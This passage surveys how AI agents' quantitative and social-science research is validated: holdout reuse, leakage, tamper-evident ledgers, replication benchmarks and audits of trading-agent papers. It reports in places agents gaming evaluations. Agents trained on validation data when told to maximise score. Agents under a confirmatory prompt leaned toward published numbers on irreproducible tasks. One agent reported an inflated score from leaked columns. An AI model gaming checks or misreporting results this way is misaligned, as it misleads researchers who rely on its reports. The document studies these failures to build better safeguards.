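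Data snooping is possible even with a tiny vocabulary. Seven kinds of raw data, five operations and 20 window lengths give 700 simple signals, and about 245,000 differences between pairs of them. The best strategy that Gencay's agent found followed all of the system's rules but did badly on later data.

Finally, the restrictions apply only to the agent, not to the people who run it. AQuA returns only validation scores during a search, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a person with direct access to the stored data could look at the final test period. They treat that period's isolation as something to audit, because it depends partly on the operator's discipline.

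### The cost of a small vocabulary

Restricting what an agent can write to prevent leaks can also rule out good ideas. Conditions in the current JSON format, as Zhang describes it, refer only to earlier price moves, so an agent apparently could not write the Monday-and-Tuesday options rule described in the first section. Excluding that rule would have done little harm, because it failed its final test, but the format would also exclude a real weekday effect. Somebody would have to extend the trusted code before an agent could test one.

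Gencay's experience shows how much work an extension can take. A human trader's system entered and left positions under different rules, so its next action depended on what it already held. The existing components could not represent this system because they calculated a position from the current signal alone. Gencay added a component that remembers positions and rebuilt the system as a graph of 84 steps. Gencay then checked its entry and exit conditions against the original program and found that they matched on every bar of price data.

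*FactorEngine* (Lin, Feng et al., 2026) argues that a fixed vocabulary makes the limits of the search "permanently human-defined", so its agent writes Python functions instead. A contract specifies the functions' inputs, outputs and permitted libraries, and forbids look-ahead. A validation step checks each function for violations.

They compared this system with two agents that search over symbolic formulas. They added each system's signals to a standard set of 158 in a forecasting model for large Chinese companies. After 200 rounds, the information coefficient was 0.0319 with the free-code agent's signals and 0.0282 with those of the better formula-based agent. After 400 rounds, the two were almost equal, at 0.0315 and 0.0314. On a second group of companies, the free-code agent kept a small lead, 0.0417 to 0.0402.

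Even these differences may not come from free code. The free-code system also tried 20 parameter settings for each idea, which improved its signals considerably in a separate test. Some of what it wrote did not need Python either. For example, the first version of a program based on a chart pattern in a brokerage report compared prices over three days using lags and arithmetic, which are also in AQuA's vocabulary.

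*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) measures the loss in performance more directly, on programming problems outside finance. When a model only generated candidate programs, it solved more problems in free-form Python than in a restricted language in all 15 settings, by 1.7 to 12.2 problems on average. The gap almost closed when an evolutionary search then modified and recombined the programs. The search solved 60.3 problems in Python and 58.4 in the restricted language, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

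A plausible reason is that a program can easily swap parts of code written in a restricted language, whereas changing one piece of arbitrary Python often breaks it. *Alpha Discovery via Grammar-Guided Learning and Search* (2026) makes a similar case for trading signals and calls the choice of vocabulary a "language design problem". The language must be rich enough to express real effects and structured enough to search efficiently.

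Gencay, Zhang, and Guo and colleagues do not compare their restricted agents with unrestricted ones on the same data, so it is uncertain how much the restrictions hinder trading research. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because an unrestricted agent could score higher by finding better signals or by using future data. To tell which, researchers would need simulated markets in which they know the real effects.

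### Research whose operations nobody can list

The approach works well in trading because every piece of data has a date, which makes look-ahead easy to rule out. It is harder to apply where nobody knows in advance which analyses a project will need.

*A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) restricts the order of steps but not the choice of method. A researcher or agent can train many kinds of model, but only through eight operations, such as splitting the data, fitting a model and evaluating it. The software keeps a fingerprint of each part of the split data. It blocks training on the test part, or on any table that has not been through the split.

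This prevents some common mistakes, but the software cannot detect anything that happens before the split. If an agent rescales a column using the average of the full dataset and then splits the table, the software accepts it. This is the full-sample preprocessing that DeepSeek V4 Flash usually missed in code. An agent can also split the same data again with a different random seed, and the software will treat the result as a new test set. The method assumes a complete table with known answers, so it does not cover data that arrive continuously or have no labels.

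Particle physicists have tried combining approved tools with code the agent writes itself. *HEPTAPOD* (2025) recommends tools for steps that recur across many studies, and generated code for exploratory work whose output nobody can anticipate. In its search for leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, the agent used tested tools for the analysis and wrote its own Python only for the final histogram. Unlike a tool, which people can validate once, generated code has to be checked on every run.

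*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which agents write the calculations but must pass results between stages in a fixed format, making it easier to find the stage where something failed. But even if the format requires an agent to list the observations it excluded, the list doesn't show whether the agent was right to exclude them. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) draws the same distinction between checking that a record is well formed and judging whether the evidence answers the question, which takes knowledge of the field.

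Other systems give agents more freedom. The agents in *Mimosa Framework* (2026) write Python throughout, which lets them use software libraries that scientists have developed over decades. A fixed list of operations would have to reproduce those libraries' functions or omit them.

Designers could also restrict the data instead of the code. If a program gives the agent's code only the records that existed on each simulated date, the code cannot read a later price, whatever operations it contains. In a medical study, designers could similarly hide measurements taken after an exposure, which would prevent the faulty adjustment in the alcohol and vaccination experiment. Restricting data by date would not prevent errors unrelated to timing, such as leaving out a cause of both the exposure and the outcome.

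Roth has not yet tested whether restricting the order of steps reduces mistakes. The proposed experiment would compare leakage in code written by two groups of about 25 students, one using the eight operations and the other using an ordinary machine-learning library. Roth predicts the same reduction for code written by language models but has not tested that either.

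## Holdout data and how it gets used up

An agent that can write only safe formulas can still find a lucky one by trying thousands. Trading researchers guard against this by splitting the data into three parts, much as machine-learning researchers do. The agent searches freely in the discovery data and compares a few finalists on the validation data. Someone then tests the winner on the holdout data. If a strategy won by chance, its performance should fall back to its true level there, because the holdout played no part in choosing it.

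The holdout gives less protection each time the agent uses it. If the winning strategy fails and the agent tests another on the same holdout, it has started to select strategies by their holdout scores, just as it earlier selected them by their scores on the discovery data.

Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on the same 1,000 yes-or-no holdout questions. Each model's score typically differs from 50% by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The best of the 1,000 scores is on average 3.2 times that far above 50%, so the best model appears to be right about 55% of the time. With only ten models, the best would appear to be right about 52.4% of the time.

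An agent that uses earlier scores to design its next attempt can do more damage. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which someone submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and answers each case by a majority vote among them. Each kept submission matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 submissions and 1,000 cases, the combined answers would score about 71% on the holdout but be right only half the time on new cases. An agent could do something similar by accident if it averaged the models that had done best on the holdout.

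### Revealing fewer scores

Blum and Hardt wrote for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Under their Ladder method, a team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. If $S_t$ is the true holdout score of submission $t$ and $\eta$ is the margin, the team sees

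$$R_t = \begin{cases} S_t \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } S_t > R_{t-1} + \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the margin is one point and the previous best is 60%, a submission that scores 60.6% gets the answer "60%", and one that scores 61.8% gets "62%". The attack above fails because the team cannot tell which of its random submissions did slightly better than chance.

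The displayed score can rise only about 100 times with this margin, however many submissions the team makes, so the team learns little from it about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's worst-case error grows no faster than the cube root of $\log(k)/n$, for $k$ submissions and $n$ cases. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from a thousand submissions to a million raises the Ladder's bound by about a quarter, but multiplies $\sqrt{k/n}$ by about 32.

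They also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle, and the rankings barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows that the method does little harm to rankings, but not that it reduces overfitting.

The Ladder is weaker against someone with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of holdout cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An operator who runs fifty copies of an agent, gives each its own Ladder and picks the best result would have the same problem, so the copies should share a single Ladder.

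### Agents that reuse a benchmark

A self-improving agent changes its own code, or a model it is building, and keeps the changes that raise its score on a fixed benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons the agent may keep a change that does not help. It picks the highest-scoring of several candidates in each round, which may have scored well by luck, it runs many rounds, and it uses results from the same benchmark to design later candidates. The Bonferroni correction can account for the number of candidates and rounds, but it assumes that the benchmark data did not influence the candidates.

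Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which candidate it accepted, if any. The agent then learns nothing else about the benchmark, so the researchers can count every sequence of decisions that might have occurred and divide the permitted error among them. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison receives an error allowance of

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

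Here $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of any false acceptance in the whole run. The binomial term counts the rounds in which the earlier acceptances could have happened, and the powers of $K$ count the candidates that could have won.

With $\alpha$ at 5% and eight candidates per round, the allowance is 0.0016 in the first round. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, it falls to about two in a billion. A candidate must then win about 80 of every 100 tasks on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds, compared with 59 under an ordinary 5% test.

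Sun and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model that proposed changes to a program for classifying forest land. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 benchmark cases. They then tested every accepted change on 50,000 separate cases. The table covers 30 runs per method.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False acceptances, all runs | True improvement (points) | Overstatement by the benchmark (points) |
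|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if it raises the score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary 5% test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

REUSE probably beat the Bonferroni correction because it is more lenient early on, when the starting program leaves the most room for improvement. Its first-round allowance is 50 times larger. With 10,000 benchmark cases the two methods finished close together, at 7.19 and 6.90 points.

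Keeping the best candidate produced an equally good program, even though about a fifth of the accepted changes did not help. Someone who only wants a good classifier might therefore not care about false acceptances. They matter more for a research agent, because each accepted change may be published as an improvement.

Reusing validation data does surprisingly little harm in many machine-learning tasks. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude Opus agents run up to several hundred experiments on each of eight tasks. The agents' validation scores stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout throughout. Replacing the numerical scores with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", did not reduce the agents' performance.

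Their explanation is that successful methods can be described briefly. A new agent that received only the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (word fragments) roughly matched the original agent in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can hold little information about the peculiarities of thousands of validation cases.

The researchers could still make the agents overfit by giving them direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. This is a good reason to let agents query a scoring program without giving them the data behind it.

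The encouraging result may not extend to backtests. The validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' study had at least 5,000 cases, but five years of monthly returns provide only 60 observations, and a real trading signal in them is weak compared with the noise.

### A holdout that opens once

Zhang's method is stricter than either of these and lets each campaign open its holdout only once. Before the first test, the program records the permitted vocabulary, the dates of each period, the assumed costs, the number of trials and the conditions for acceptance. It then computes a hash of these rules, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Changing a rule requires starting a new campaign.

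A strategy must meet every condition. It has to make money after costs, stay profitable at higher costs, and trade often enough to be tested. The program also resamples whole weeks of results 2,000 times, and the strategy passes only if the low end of the resampled profits is above zero. At most three finalists go on to validation, where the test is stricter when there are more finalists.

The program that runs the search cannot open the holdout. When someone orders it opened, the system writes a permanent receipt before reading any data, so the holdout counts as used even if the program then crashes. This prevents an operator from seeing a bad result, blaming a technical fault and trying again.

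Every proposal, refusal and result also goes into a ledger in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If anyone edits or deletes an old entry, the hashes no longer match and the campaign stops. But someone who controls the whole ledger could rewrite an entry and recompute every later hash. Outsiders can rule this out only if they hold a copy of an earlier hash.

The clearest test of the system came from a rule that a language model proposed for trading QQQ options on Mondays and Tuesdays. The rule was to sell a put option and buy a cheaper one if the net premium exceeded 10% of the gap between the two strike prices.

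| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 – August 2025 | August 2025 – February 2026 | February – August 2026 |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Average profit per trade (% of the gap) | 5.69 | 4.82 | 0.52 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

The rule met eight of the nine holdout conditions and stayed profitable with doubled costs. But it lost money in one half of the period, and Zhang rejected it.

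Six months is too short to prove the rule is worthless. Its true Sharpe ratio could be well above 0.26 or below zero, and the validation result was just as imprecise. That result may also have been less independent than it looked, because the rule came from the campaign's thirteenth run and earlier runs may have used the same validation period.

When Zhang was ready to open the holdout, the file with the exact rule was gone. Testing a best guess and then correcting it would have meant looking at the holdout twice, so Zhang reconstructed the rule and checked that it reproduced the recorded discovery ratio to six decimal places before opening it. The system now stores the rule's specification with the ledger.

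Freezing the conditions also matters when a strategy nearly passes. One version of a similar trade on SPY met all but one condition, which it missed by about 0.01% of the gap between strike prices. A small change to the threshold would have let it pass. Zhang kept the threshold and tested the same trade on QQQ, where it failed the same condition.

Most of the roughly two dozen campaigns ended earlier. None of 40 overnight option trades proposed by a language model passed discovery, and none of 120 rules for managing an open option position beat holding it. Zhang left one holdout unopened because every idea had already failed validation, and opening it could only have spoiled the data for later use.

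Two findings survived. Shares with an unusually high proportion of trading away from public exchanges did worse afterwards in every year from 2021 to 2026, and shares that fell on days when the whole market crashed tended to recover. The campaign that found the recovery was meant to show the opposite, so the recovery would be worth a fresh test. Many of the campaigns tested fixed lists of rules rather than a model's proposals, so they are better evidence about the safeguards than about what agents can discover.

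### Profits that came from a rising market

At first, the validation conditions did not separate skill from market drift, the tendency of prices to rise over time. One overnight trade that gained when the S&P 500 rose passed every condition with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56% of its profit came from the index's rise, and the rest was not reliably above zero.

Zhang now removes this effect with a regression:

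$$\text{profit} = a + b \times \text{market move} + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose a trade gains half of any rise in the index, and the index rises by 0.10% on an average night. The trade then earns 0.05% a night from drift alone. If its average profit is 0.06% a night, only the remaining 0.01%, the value of $a$, could reflect skill, so $a$ is the part to test.

A holdout does not solve this problem if the market rises in every period. Zhang found a warning sign in a campaign that tested 232 simple rules on eight funds. Four rules passed discovery, but some bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise. The condition therefore added nothing, and the profit came from owning the funds while they rose. All three finalists then failed validation. An agent can easily check for this by testing the opposite of any condition that seems to work.

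### Why validation days must come later

Choosing validation cases at random, as people do for many datasets, fails for prices because neighbouring days resemble each other. Suppose a model predicts each share's return over the next 20 trading days. Monday's and Tuesday's outcomes share 19 of their 20 days. If Monday is in the training data and Tuesday is in the validation data, the model can score well on Tuesday by repeating what it learned about Monday, which won't help it predict next month.

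*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) compares the validation results that agents report with their scores on later data. The researchers work at Everesteer, which runs a forecasting contest on futures data with the dates and instrument names hidden. In one experiment, agents running four Claude models built forecasting models and reported how well these had done on validation data the agents had chosen themselves. The researchers then scored the forecasts on four later years that the agents could not check, using the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Typical scores were 0.10 to 0.13.

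Of the 28 runs that validated on randomly chosen days, 26 reported a score more than 0.2 too high. In the 115 runs that validated on a separate stretch of time, the median reported score was 0.009 too low. The agents chose their own methods, so the two groups also differed in other ways, including which model ran them. But when the prompt required every agent to use blocks of consecutive days with a gap between training and validation, no reported score was more than 0.049 too high.

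Even a chronological split needs a gap between the training and validation periods. If training ends on Friday and validation starts on Monday, the last training outcomes depend on returns from the validation period. Bencsik and colleagues needed a gap of at least 21 trading days for their 20-day outcomes, and they left 41.

Several agents running Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 avoided the mistake without help, because they noticed that neighbouring days leaked information and changed their split. This is some of the best evidence that agents can find a flaw in their own validation unprompted, but the models differed widely. Sonnet 5.5 used random days in 18 of the 35 runs on seven of the prompts, compared with five for Opus 5.5 and none for Fable 5.1.

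A correct split can still mislead if it covers an unusual period. The researchers also scored the forecasts on a practice year before the four test years. That year happened to go against the pattern of the longer history, and 96% of the valid runs scored below zero on it. In the test years, 98% scored above zero every year.

In a related experiment, agents could see their scores on the practice year before they bet virtual money on their forecasts for the later years. Eight agents reversed their forecasts because of the practice scores, giving one bad year more weight than the whole training history. Five of the eight did this even though their own validation had been positive. Of the 25 bets on reversed forecasts, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the 714 other bets.

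### How many years a holdout needs

The Everesteer agents had four further years and strong signals. Most trading strategies need longer. By the formula in the first section, a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs

$$\left(\frac{2}{0.6}\right)^2 \approx 11 \text{ years}$$

of new data to reach a t-statistic of 2, as Gencay points out. Even this is optimistic. Luck moves the measured value up or down, so after eleven years the strategy would still fall short about half the time. An 80% chance of passing requires about 22 years.

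| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Gencay tested a well-known strategy that buys assets whose prices have been rising. It earned 55% over nine held-out years with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, for a t-statistic of only 1.5. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence against a moderately good strategy.

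Combining strategies can shorten the wait. Four independent strategies, each with a ratio of 0.6, form a portfolio with a ratio of 1.2, which needs a little under three years. But an agent's strategies are often variants of one idea, and four copies of the same strategy have no more statistical power than one.

Eleven years of reserved old data cannot fully replace waiting for new data, because the language model was probably trained on text about those years. Confirming a strategy that an agent designed in an hour may therefore take its operator a decade, which makes it tempting to reuse the holdout.

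### When the holdout contains the same leak

A holdout can catch lucky results because they usually don't repeat in new data, but it misses data or code errors that affect both periods. If a price file omits failed companies, for example, splitting it at 2020 leaves them out of both parts. Gencay's planted look-ahead strategy likewise did well in both periods. Similar discovery and holdout scores can therefore mean that the signal is real or that both periods contain the same error.

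Wang looks for such leaks with a version of the earlier test that alters later prices. The benchmark replays an agent's recorded replies on three copies of the market, with random prices and headlines after a chosen day, and checks whether anything the agent saw up to that day changes. A leak that lasts one evening shows up only if the changes begin on a day when the agent made a decision. Wang's agents decided every fifth trading day, so the test could miss such a leak if the changes began on the wrong day.

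Holdout data are more reliable when the agent's code cannot fill them in with later information. In the Everesteer experiment, one agent running Haiku 4.5 used other outcome columns as inputs and reported a validation score of 0.87. Those columns were blank in the test file, and its forecasts scored 0.017 there. If the columns had been filled in, the holdout would have confirmed the false result.

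Waiting for new prices has the same effect, since tomorrow's return does not exist when the program runs. Zhang's system can prepare such a test by recording the hash of a hypothesis and its scoring code now, then running the code once when the data arrive. New prices do not reveal every error, however. A rule that profits from bid-ask bounce will also appear to profit on next year's recorded trades, and the error may not be discovered until somebody tries to trade at those prices.

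## Replication and re-testing of earlier results

A researcher can check an earlier result by testing the claim on new data, running the original code again, or rebuilding the analysis from its written description. People call all three replication, but each exposes different errors.

Running the same code on the same data shows whether the reported numbers came from that code, but not whether the code is right. If a program leaks future data by dividing by the whole day's trading volume, rerunning it will repeat the leak and produce the same high score, so the inflated score will look confirmed.

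Rebuilding code from its description can expose such a leak if the description doesn't contain it. The description of AQuA's volume signal mentioned only past trading, so an agent writing new code from it would probably have used only past volume. The original and new scores would then have differed, giving somebody a reason to look for the cause. But a rebuild tested on the same prices won't expose a rule that did well by luck, because the rule will do well again.

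| Error | Same code, same data | New code from the description | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead in the code | Not exposed | Exposed, unless the description includes it | Exposed only if the later information is missing when the code runs |
| Remembered look-ahead | Not exposed | Not exposed if a model still makes the forecasts | Exposed if the data come from after the model's training |
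| Survivorship bias | Not exposed | Exposed only with a more complete dataset | Exposed only if the new data include failures |
| Microstructure artifact | Not exposed | Exposed only with quotes and realistic costs | Exposed only with quotes or real trades |
| Data snooping | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed, given enough data |

### Agents that re-run other people's code

SocSci-Repro-Bench, the benchmark in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, has 221 tasks from 54 papers. An agent receives a paper's data and code, with the title and authors removed, and must report a specific result, such as a coefficient to three decimal places. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93% of the tasks correctly, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62%. Codex often failed because the code needed missing software or pointed to folders on the original author's computer,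 problems that Claude Code fixed every time.

These scores don't show that agents can detect false results, because the benchmark contains none. The researchers ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the publication every time. The exceptions are ten tasks with missing data or code, for which the correct answer is that the result can't be reproduced.

Both agents got all ten right when they had only the data and code. The researchers then added the published paper and, in a further test, a confirmatory prompt that told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones.

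| What the agent received | Claude Code, ten irreproducible tasks | Codex, ten irreproducible tasks | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Data, code and paper | 63.3% | 90.0% | 94.5% | 65.4% |
| Data, code, paper and confirmatory prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% | 94.1% | 74.1% |

Claude Code's accuracy on the ten tasks was 100% without the paper, 63% with the paper, and 70% with both the paper and the confirmatory prompt. The researchers describe this as a fall from 100% to 70% under the prompt, but the paper alone accounts for the drop. For Codex, most of the drop came when the researchers added the prompt. Each percentage is based on 30 answers, from three runs of each task, so Claude Code's change from 63% to 70% is a difference of two answers.

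Codex's better overall score may partly reflect the same fault. On the other 211 tasks, the correct answer is the published one, so an agent that has the paper could score by copying it. Both agents also solved all 54 social science tasks in an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, when they could see the papers' titles and authors. With those details hidden, Claude Code solved 89% and Codex 76%. Anyone using an agent to verify a result should probably withhold the published numbers until the agent has produced its own.

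*REPRO-Bench* (2025) is closer to a test of whether agents can catch spurious results, because they have to judge how well the findings of 112 papers reproduce, and some don't. The best agent chose the right score on a four-point scale 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The agents tested are now old, and current ones may do much better.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

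In their study of immigration and social policy, Alizadeh and colleagues also asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from an earlier paper on the subject. With the original code, both agents matched the published numbers. With only a description of the methods, they exactly matched at most about 1% of the coefficients, although Claude Code got the sign and statistical significance right for 69% and Codex for 78%.

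Most of the remaining errors the researchers inspected came from details the original paper left out. In one survey, for example, an income of 999,996 meant the person had not answered. If 1% of respondents have that code and the rest earn 30,000 on average, a program that treats it as real income will calculate an average of about 39,700. An agent working from the paper alone had to guess how the authors handled this code.

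In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents rebuild the main result of each of 324 finance papers. They counted a result as reproduced if the new estimate had the published sign, a p-value of at most 0.10 and roughly the published size. By that standard, the agents reproduced 42% of the claims that reported an effect. They reproduced 15 of the 18 claims for which they could find the original authors' data or code, compared with 39% of the rest.

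The 58% of results that the agents failed to replicate may still be correct. In 87% of the failures where both sample sizes were known, the agents' sample size differed from the published one by more than 1%. The databases had also changed since the original studies. The 42% replication rate therefore depends on both how well agents can rebuild a study and how reliable finance papers are.

Gao and Xiao then re-estimated each claim under many defensible alternative analyses, typically 192. On average, 68% of the estimates kept the published sign, but only 25% both kept the sign and were significant at the 10% level. Re-estimating claims this way can give a hint of data snooping without new data, because a result found by searching through analyses should weaken when the analysis changes.

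The reproduced claims show that pattern. Under the statistical test that the agents had fixed in advance, the authors' own analysis supported the claim in 81% of cases, compared with 64% when one thing in the analysis was changed and 47% when three or more were. Part of the decline comes from how the claims were selected. A claim counted as reproduced only if the authors' own analysis gave a significant result, so other analyses would tend to look weaker even if nobody had searched for a significant one.

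### Nine stock anomalies and one false survivor

Quantpedia's *Guardrails Make the Researcher* describes an agent that rebuilt published strategies and tested them on later data. Vlad Rodeski, who builds such agents, carried out the study, and Quantpedia, which catalogues trading strategies, reviewed and published it. Rodeski gave the agent nine papers on anomalies, which are patterns in US share returns that appear to offer unusual profits. The agent tested these anomalies on data from 2000 to 2022 and then on data from 2023 to 2025. The data covered about 31,000 delisted tickers as well as 30,000 active ones, which removed the usual source of survivorship bias.

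At first, the agent worked from the papers' abstracts. One paper, by Arendarski, studies shares that have fallen by at least 50% relative to the market over 500 trading days. The agent built nearly the opposite, a momentum strategy, which buys recent winners. It also excluded shares priced below $5, a default borrowed from another study, although Arendarski's limit was $0.50. The $5 limit would have excluded the kind of share the paper studies, such as one that had fallen from $8 to $3.

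Both mistakes produce code that runs normally. To prevent them, the agent now has to fill in a card before any backtest, quoting word for word how the paper defines its eligible shares, its signal and its filters. A check then compares the strategy with those quotations. Quoting works better than summarizing because a mistaken summary can match mistaken code. The card can't supply a rule that the paper leaves out, such as what to do with an income of 999,996.

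The agent did a lot correctly. It built and ran the whole process, and its leading results held up in a second backtesting program. It also traced one false finding, that low-priced shares outperform, to a single column of data. Many price files lower past prices to account for later share splits. If a share trades at $100 in 2010 and each share is later split into ten, these files show the 2010 price as $10. Companies usually split their shares after a large rise, so a rule that buys low-priced shares in such a file tends to pick ones that later rose.

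The strategy multiplied its money by about 500 with the adjusted prices but lost nearly everything with the prices investors actually saw. In another backtest, one suspended share with a corrupt price record produced a 76% gain in a month and raised the strategy's growth over 27 years from 16-fold to 38-fold.

The worst error made a strategy look successful, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.95 on the 2023 to 2025 data. The strategy in the original paper, by Zhu, Sun and Stivers, buys recent losers and bets against recent winners, using only shares far below their highest price of the past year. The agent had instead bought recent losers that were near their highs and bet against recent winners that were far below theirs. When Rodeski had the strategy rebuilt as published, it lost money on the later data.

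The later data had not exposed this mistake because they tested the strategy the agent built. A Sharpe ratio of 1.95 over three years gives a t-statistic of about 3.4, which would pass a correction for nine tests. The accidental strategy replaced almost all of its holdings every month, which would be expensive. It might still work, but its profit was not evidence for the published anomaly.

Rodeski concludes that none of the nine anomalies survived on the later data, but three years is too short to tell much about whether an anomaly is real. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would reach a t-statistic of 2 in only about 13% of three-year periods, so most real anomalies of that size would fail too.

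The study is also weak evidence that agents notice their own errors. The agent ran some of the checks itself, but people added others after finding mistakes, and there is no count of how many mistakes the agent and the people each found. Rodeski proposes a better test, in which an agent would judge papers without seeing their known replication results.

### Two trading agents over twenty years

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-tested two published trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, using a framework called FINSABER. The original tests had covered five or six assets for six months.

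Li and colleagues first repeated the test on the original period. FinMem had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla shares, but the repeat gave 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. The prices were the same, so the gap can't be due to luck in the market and must come from the model, the settings, the assumed trading costs or random variation between runs. It is hard to tell which, because earlier papers left out details such as the exact trading costs.

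The researchers then extended the test to cover 2004 to 2024. They drew shares from the S&P 500's membership at the start of each test window, including companies that later disappeared. They chose shares in several ways, including picking five at random and picking recent winners. The table shows the average results for individual shares.

| Strategy | Random shares: Sharpe ratio | Random shares: annual return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return |
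|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |

FinAgent earned more than holding the recent winners, but its risk-adjusted return was lower. The part of its return not due to market exposure was not statistically significant.

The re-test is good evidence that the original results don't generalise, but it doesn't show which error produced them. It changed both the shares and the period, so survivorship bias, data snooping and an unusual six months could each have contributed. The models' training data probably included information about much of the period. That should have helped the agents, which makes their poor results more convincing but would have made good results hard to interpret.

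### What published trading papers leave out

Most trading papers would be difficult to re-test. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, the November 2026 audit of 91 papers, found that 75 included a trading test and only 22 of those had released their code. In 29 of the 75, a reader cannot tell whether the model's training ended before the test began. About half of the 75 deduct no trading costs, 30 assume a flat rate, and only seven estimate costs from data.

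Among the 69 papers that gave a test length, the median was 12 months, and 18 tested for six months or less. Among the 13 papers that state a Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, the median is 2, which over 12 months gives a t-statistic of 2. A typical headline result would therefore be borderline significant even if the researchers had tried only one strategy.

Of the 23 papers that reported a trial count without correcting for it, 13 counted repeated runs of one configuration with different random seeds. Such runs measure how much an agent's results vary, but their number doesn't show how many strategies the researchers tried.

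Language models coded the papers for this audit. A script confirmed that every supporting quotation appeared in the paper, and a second coder, who checked 18 papers, agreed on at least 89% of the judgements in each coding category. The papers came from one curated collection, so the shares may not hold for the wider literature. The audit's author sells research tools.

A smaller review supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 studies and found none that fully documented the timing of its information, the model's possible memory of the period, the choice of assets, the costs or the selection of settings. The FinMem study selected the risk setting with the highest return in the test period, which is data snooping. The FinCon study considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods,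 so its choice of companies used information from the future.

A faithful replication would repeat both errors because they are part of the published method. An agent could find them by reading the method's description before writing any code.

Xia, You and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Agentic Trading*. Of 80 trading systems, they count 47 that report trading costs and 48 with some control for survivorship bias. The figure for costs is close to the audit's, but the figure for survivorship bias is hard to reconcile with the review by Xu and colleagues, who found no backtest that reconstructed past index membership or described what happened when a company left the market. The samples differ, and Xia and colleagues probably accepted weaker evidence of a control.

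### Whether repeated runs count as replication

An agent can repeat an analysis a hundred times overnight, which helps show how much its approach varies between runs. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that models wrote different analyses even with identical prompts and settings, so a single run may be unrepresentative. But Xu and colleagues point out that extra runs "do not create independent market histories".

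Suppose market luck typically moves a five-year Sharpe ratio by 0.45, and variation between an agent's runs moves it by 0.30. The combined uncertainty of one run is √(0.45² + 0.30²), or 0.54. Averaging a hundred runs on the same prices reduces it only to 0.45, because market luck affects every run in the same way. Gencay's five repeated searches have this limitation, since they all used the same shares and dates.

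Using different models helps less than it might seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If $n$ equally good forecasters have errors with correlation $r$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. For the three models, that is about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2, a typical figure in earlier research, would be worth about 2.1.

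Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises one forecaster usually surprises the others. The human figure also comes from different questions, and forecasting differs from data analysis. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer, so checks by better models may be less independent.

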